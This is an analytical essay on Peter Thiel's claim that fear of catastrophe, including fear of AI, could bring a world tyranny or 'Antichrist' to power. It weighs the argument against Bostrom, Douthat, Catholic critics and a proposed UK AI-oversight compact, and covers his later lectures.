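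Thiel's pause spread mostly as part of a joke about him as a villain, and many who shared the joke may never have heard what he said next. The most popular posts were not mainly about survival. One on X joked that the interviewer had used "tricky gotchas" by asking Thiel whether he was the Antichrist and whether he hoped humanity would continue. It drew more than 48,000 likes in two days. An AI-generated selfie of Thiel with a distorted JD Vance drew more than 50,000 in one day. By contrast, a post that accused Thiel of being "in no way enthusiastic" about human survival had about 5,000 after three days. On Reddit, a clip of the question about the tools made by his company, Palantir, received more than 5,400 upvotes.

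The Times reran the interview on *Hard Fork* two weeks later. The description of that episode, The New York Times' *Interesting Times* (2025), mentions stagnation, Trump and AI, but not the pause. Douthat later discussed the conversation with the conservative writer Jonah Goldberg on The Dispatch's *Apocalypse Now*. The summary of that episode lists the Antichrist and "performative apocalypticism", but not the question about survival.

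Thiel told Douthat at the time that the question contained many others, and he does not appear to have explained the hesitation further in public since. He has lectured on the Antichrist in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville, but Tuddenham's account of the lectures, which covers AI regulation, the pope and effective altruism, does not mention him returning to the exchange.

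## How does fear of catastrophe bring the Antichrist to power, and does the argument hold?

Thiel wants technology to transform human life, but he expects frightened people to stop it. Late in the interview he told Douthat that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon. Armageddon is the final battle in the Book of Revelation, but Thiel uses the word for any catastrophe caused by war, disease, climate change or AI.

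He had explained the idea more fully in October 2024, when Peter Robinson interviewed him for the Hoover Institution. They discussed two stories from the early 20th century, Vladimir Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist and Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World*. In both, a charismatic man comes to rule the world, but neither writer gives a convincing reason why everyone submits to him. Thiel called this a "plot hole" and thought the atomic bomb had supplied the missing reason. Before 1945 people could not imagine weapons that might end civilisation, so a promise of safety had much less power over them.

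His argument has four steps:

1. Constant talk of catastrophe frightens people until they want safety above everything else.
2. Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI all cross borders, so safety seems to require an authority over the whole world.
3. That authority halts dangerous technology, which means watching everyone. To stop people programming AI, Thiel said, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
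4. The result is lasting tyranny. The economy stagnates, no rival state is left to oppose the government, and nobody can escape by moving abroad.

The middle step of this argument draws on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asks what could protect civilisation if some future invention let a small group destroy it, and considers very effective policing and global governance as possible answers. Thiel treats these measures as a plan to be carried out, although Bostrom also discusses the danger that such powers would lead to tyranny.

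Thiel leaves open whether the Antichrist is a person, an ideology or a system of government. He told Robinson that it "probably presents as a great humanitarian". He also thinks the bargain might not achieve its aim, because a world state could still lose control of AI.

### "Peace and safety"

Thiel calls "peace and safety" the slogan of the Antichrist and cites 1 Thessalonians 5:3. Paul writes there that destruction will come suddenly while people are saying those words, which is usually read to mean that Christ's return will surprise people who believe all is well. Nobody in the verse offers safety in exchange for power, and Paul does not discuss the "man of sin", whom Christians identify as the Antichrist, until his second letter to the Thessalonians.

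The ESV Study Bible links the verse to Jeremiah 6:14, where false prophets assure people that all is well even though an invasion is coming. The parallel suits Thiel's opponents better, since they are the ones warning of danger. Some evangelical writers on prophecy connect the verse with a false peace under the Antichrist, so Thiel's reading has precedents. But that reading is too disputed to support a political theory, which needs evidence from history.

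He gave Douthat two modern examples. He said the FDA regulates drugs "de facto in the whole world" because other countries defer to it. He said the same of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, arguing that a company could not design a modular reactor and "just build it in Argentina".

Argentina is a poor example of a country deferring to American regulators. It began building a small modular reactor of its own design, CAREM, in 2014 under its own nuclear regulator, and the project stalled mainly for lack of money. European and American drug regulators have also disagreed. In July 2024 the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, which the FDA had already approved, before reversing itself that November. Many smaller countries do follow the FDA, partly because repeating its work is expensive, but they can stop at any time. The examples show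 that caution can spread between countries without a world government. Many dictatorships also became democracies during the 50 years they cover, which is hard to reconcile with a slide towards tyranny.

### Strangelove and Thunberg

Thiel told Douthat he could imagine someone like Dr. Strangelove, the nuclear scientist in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, taking over the world in the 17th century. He thought someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg was far more likely to do so today. He argued that people now fear powerful scientists too much to follow one, but might follow someone who promised to stop science.

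Fortune (2026) describes Thiel's Antichrist as "a beneficent administrator" and observes that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. His financial interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong.

Thunberg is also a poor example, because she holds no office and years of climate activism have produced nothing like a world authority. Under the Paris climate agreement, each country sets its own target, and the United States has left it twice.

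Douthat similarly doubted that fear of technology was yet strong enough to unite the world. He said it would take a burst of dangerous progress, probably in AI, to make people that afraid. He added that the tyrant would also need the new technology, because 20th-century totalitarian governments could never learn enough about what their people were doing. Thiel answered that environmentalism was already powerful and offered Europeans their most compelling picture of the future. Douthat replied that Europe was in decline and did not dominate the world.

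Douthat made the stronger argument here. If he is right, the tyranny Thiel fears depends on the technology Thiel wants to speed up. Douthat's condition is also closer to being met than it was in June 2025, because AI is now much more capable and more politicians talk about losing control of it.

### Would the Antichrist use Palantir?

Douthat then pointed out that Thiel himself had invested in AI, military technology and surveillance, and suggested that the Antichrist might ban further progress but keep what Thiel's company Palantir had already built. Thiel replied, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." Douthat said he didn't think so either, and asked how the world would come to accept permanent authoritarian rule. Thiel answered with the FDA and nuclear examples, so he never explained what would stop a tyrant from using Palantir's software.

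Thiel has a possible defence. He and his partners started Palantir after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he has argued that better software can catch terrorists with less intrusion into everyone else's lives. Palantir's products can restrict who sees a record and log each search. These controls are useful under a government that obeys the law, but a tyrant could decide who had access and ignore the logs.

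Another of Thiel's statements makes the objection harder to answer. He told Robinson that the United States was "a natural candidate for both" the katechon, the force that restrains the Antichrist, and the Antichrist itself. Palantir sells to the American government, so by his own account an important customer could become the Antichrist.

The other statement comes from *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay Thiel published with Sam Wolfe in First Things in late 2025. They interpret Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a story about an island run by scientists, as a disguised account of the Antichrist's rise. Thiel and Wolfe argue that the island's planes and submarines make a world empire possible, since it is hard to see how any nation could otherwise conquer a planet mostly covered by water. In the essay, the Antichrist gets his power from technology, whereas in the interview he wins power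 by promising to stop it. The two accounts are compatible if a ruler stops new inventions and keeps the old ones, which is what Douthat suggested.

### The argument without the Antichrist

In a secular version of the argument, people should be suspicious when someone exaggerates a danger and demands large sacrifices to avert it, because totalitarian movements have often gained power by promising protection from a greater threat. AI safety supposedly fits this pattern. The danger is small because AI's effects will be modest and governments will probably regulate it out of existence anyway. Restricting AI would also sacrifice the only strong source of growth left, and societies without growth turn to conflict. Governments should therefore accept somewhat more risk from new technology.

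This version is easier to test, and part of it is circular. AI's safety is a reason not to regulate it, but one reason to think AI is safe is that it will be regulated.

The argument also needs a way to tell an exaggerated danger from a real one. A warning can be true even if a tyrant uses it. The September 11 attacks were real, and so was the risk of more, even though the American government used fear of further attacks to expand surveillance. Thiel accepts this point. In the first part of the Hoover Institution interview, he said of nuclear war, engineered viruses and AI weapons that "there's some truth to all of them". He complained that people who study these dangers leave out a totalitarian world government, which he considers just as serious and impossible to reverse.

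Extinction is also irreversible, so tyranny isn't the greater danger just because it could be permanent. The comparison depends on how likely each outcome is, and Thiel relies on his estimate that AI matters about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s. If he is right, strict worldwide controls would restrict freedom far more than the risk justifies. But if AI could escape human control or help a small group start a pandemic, some loss of freedom might be worth accepting.

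Thiel told Robinson that people should be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to study a danger more closely, but it isn't evidence that the danger is larger. Researchers on existential risk have also considered this danger. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* includes an essay by the economist Bryan Caplan on "the totalitarian threat", and the philosopher Toby Ord discusses permanent dystopia in *The Precipice* (2020).

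Thiel's warning is itself an appeal to fear. He describes an enemy who will seem kind and whose victory would be permanent, and says hardly anyone has noticed. The theory is difficult to disprove because a regulator's good intentions become another reason for suspicion. Thiel could answer that he is not asking anyone for more power, but fear of a world state can still strengthen a national government that promises to resist it. He praised Cold War anti-communism as a katechon, a force that holds back the Antichrist, but in the United States it also led to blacklists and loyalty investigations.

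### Why lasting tyranny is still a serious risk

The best part of Thiel's case is his account of why a world tyranny might never end. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and East Germans could compare their lives with life in the West. A world state would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours. Thiel told Robinson it would be "like East Germany with no escape".

AI could make such a government even more stable. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse to obey, and machines could do much of their work. This supports limiting what governments and companies may do with AI rather than leaving the technology unregulated.

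First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* offers a sympathetic explanation of why people might accept such a state. It draws on René Girard, the French scholar whom Thiel knew at Stanford, who thought that societies under strain unite by turning on a common enemy. The essay warns that shared dangers could now serve as that enemy, and that frightened people would then trade "freedom, dissent, and even innovation for the illusion of safety". That danger is plausible, although fear also divides countries, as it did when they competed for masks and vaccines during the Covid pandemic.

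Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost 25 years, defends him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* by pointing to his early bets on Facebook and Trump. That record is a fair reason to hear out an odd idea. But a venture investor can be wrong most of the time and still grow rich from a few successes, so the record is weak evidence that this idea is right.

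Thiel wants to avoid both catastrophe and world government. He prefers the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" to the 1946 slogan "One world or none" because both options in his question are plainly bad, which pushes people to look for a third. An essay published by the Association of Catholics in Ireland describes one possibility, a "unity of nations" in which countries give up some sovereignty without creating a centralised world state.

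### A test case: the Manchester Compact

A recent British proposal shows how far the four steps apply to actual policy. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek what it calls a Manchester Compact.

| Step in Thiel's argument | Does the proposal fit? |
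|---|---|
| Talk of catastrophe creates a demand for safety | Yes. Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction |
| Safety seems to need a world authority | Partly. Burnham wants an international agreement, but between governments that stay independent |
| The authority halts technology | No. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use |
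| Lasting tyranny follows | No. The G20 cannot enforce its agreements, and governments can ignore them |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and relies on international inspectors, yet no world state has grown out of it. That history suggests a weakness in one reply Thiel could make, that large powers start small. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Its case also shows the difficulty Bostrom was writing about, that an agreement countries can easily leave may not stop the most dangerous ones. Thiel's argument would apply much better to a worldwide AI ban with compulsory inspections and force against countries that refused.

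### From San Francisco to Nashville

After the interview, Thiel named more opponents and extended the argument to money. He gave four off-the-record lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in September and October 2025. Fortune announced the series in *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025), and recordings soon reached reporters. The Week's *Religion* cites a Washington Post report that he called critics of technology and AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". According to Particle.news' *Leaked Recordings Show Peter Thiel Cast AI Critics and Greta Thunberg*, he said the modern Antichrist is "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI research institute Thiel once funded.

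He also argued that tax treaties, sanctions and payment controls could together end financial privacy everywhere. This is a better example than drug regulation, because banks around the world obey American sanctions to keep access to dollars. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) calls the lectures "surprisingly libertarian".

Thiel gave talks in Paris, again using Thunberg as a central example (Lichtenberg, 2026), and then lectured near the Vatican in March 2026. Catholic universities initially linked to the event denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Bove's *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (2026) reports that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". Father Paolo Benanti, a former adviser to Pope Francis on AI, compared the project to "theological regime change", according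 to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). The Jesuit writer James Martin joked to The Advocate that Thiel "knows as much about the Antichrist as I do about AI", which is a criticism of his expertise rather than his argument.

Thiel responded in July with a second essay written with Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things. It argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times but said so openly only near the end of his life. Some evidence supports this, including a 2015 letter in which Benedict wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding". The essay also suggests that Benedict suspected the theologian Hans Küng, who sought world peace through a shared ethic of all religions. The evidence for this is thin. Solovyov's Antichrist has an honorary degree from Tübingen, where Küng taught, and Benedict liked to mention that detail.

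Benedict's conduct as pope suggests otherwise. He received Küng in 2005, and the Vatican's statement afterwards praised Küng's work on shared moral values. In his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict even called for "a true world political authority", limited by law. Thiel is therefore citing a pope who supported a version of the institution Thiel fears most.

Other Catholic writers object to the essay for different reasons. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, Farrow rejects Thiel's claim that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* accuses Thiel of applying the label to theologians who pursue peace between religions.

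Thiel gave four more lectures in Nashville that autumn and made the argument more personal. Tuddenham reports that Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV of using the issue of AI to distract from the church's child abuse scandals, and said Barack Obama had taken it up because Democrats "have no ideas". Even if Thiel were right about their motives, their warnings about AI could still be correct.

*Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), a hostile account by someone who attended, says Thiel blamed people like Yudkowsky for holding back AI and new financial products. He also offered the audience banknotes to make a point about financial freedom, which he said the Antichrist would abolish. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Smiley (2026) adds that guards confiscated notebooks and pens on the first night. She revives Douthat's objection, arguing that Thiel fits his own description of the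 Antichrist because he has great wealth and "the technology to help the state watch its citizens". In *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, Motycka complained that Thiel had still not identified the Antichrist after about six hours of lectures.

Thiel's view of effective altruists hardened the most. In October 2024 he told Robinson that they were "winning the argument" about AI's dangers, though he was not on their side. In Nashville he said their ideology had "brainwashed" many of the people who work on AI.
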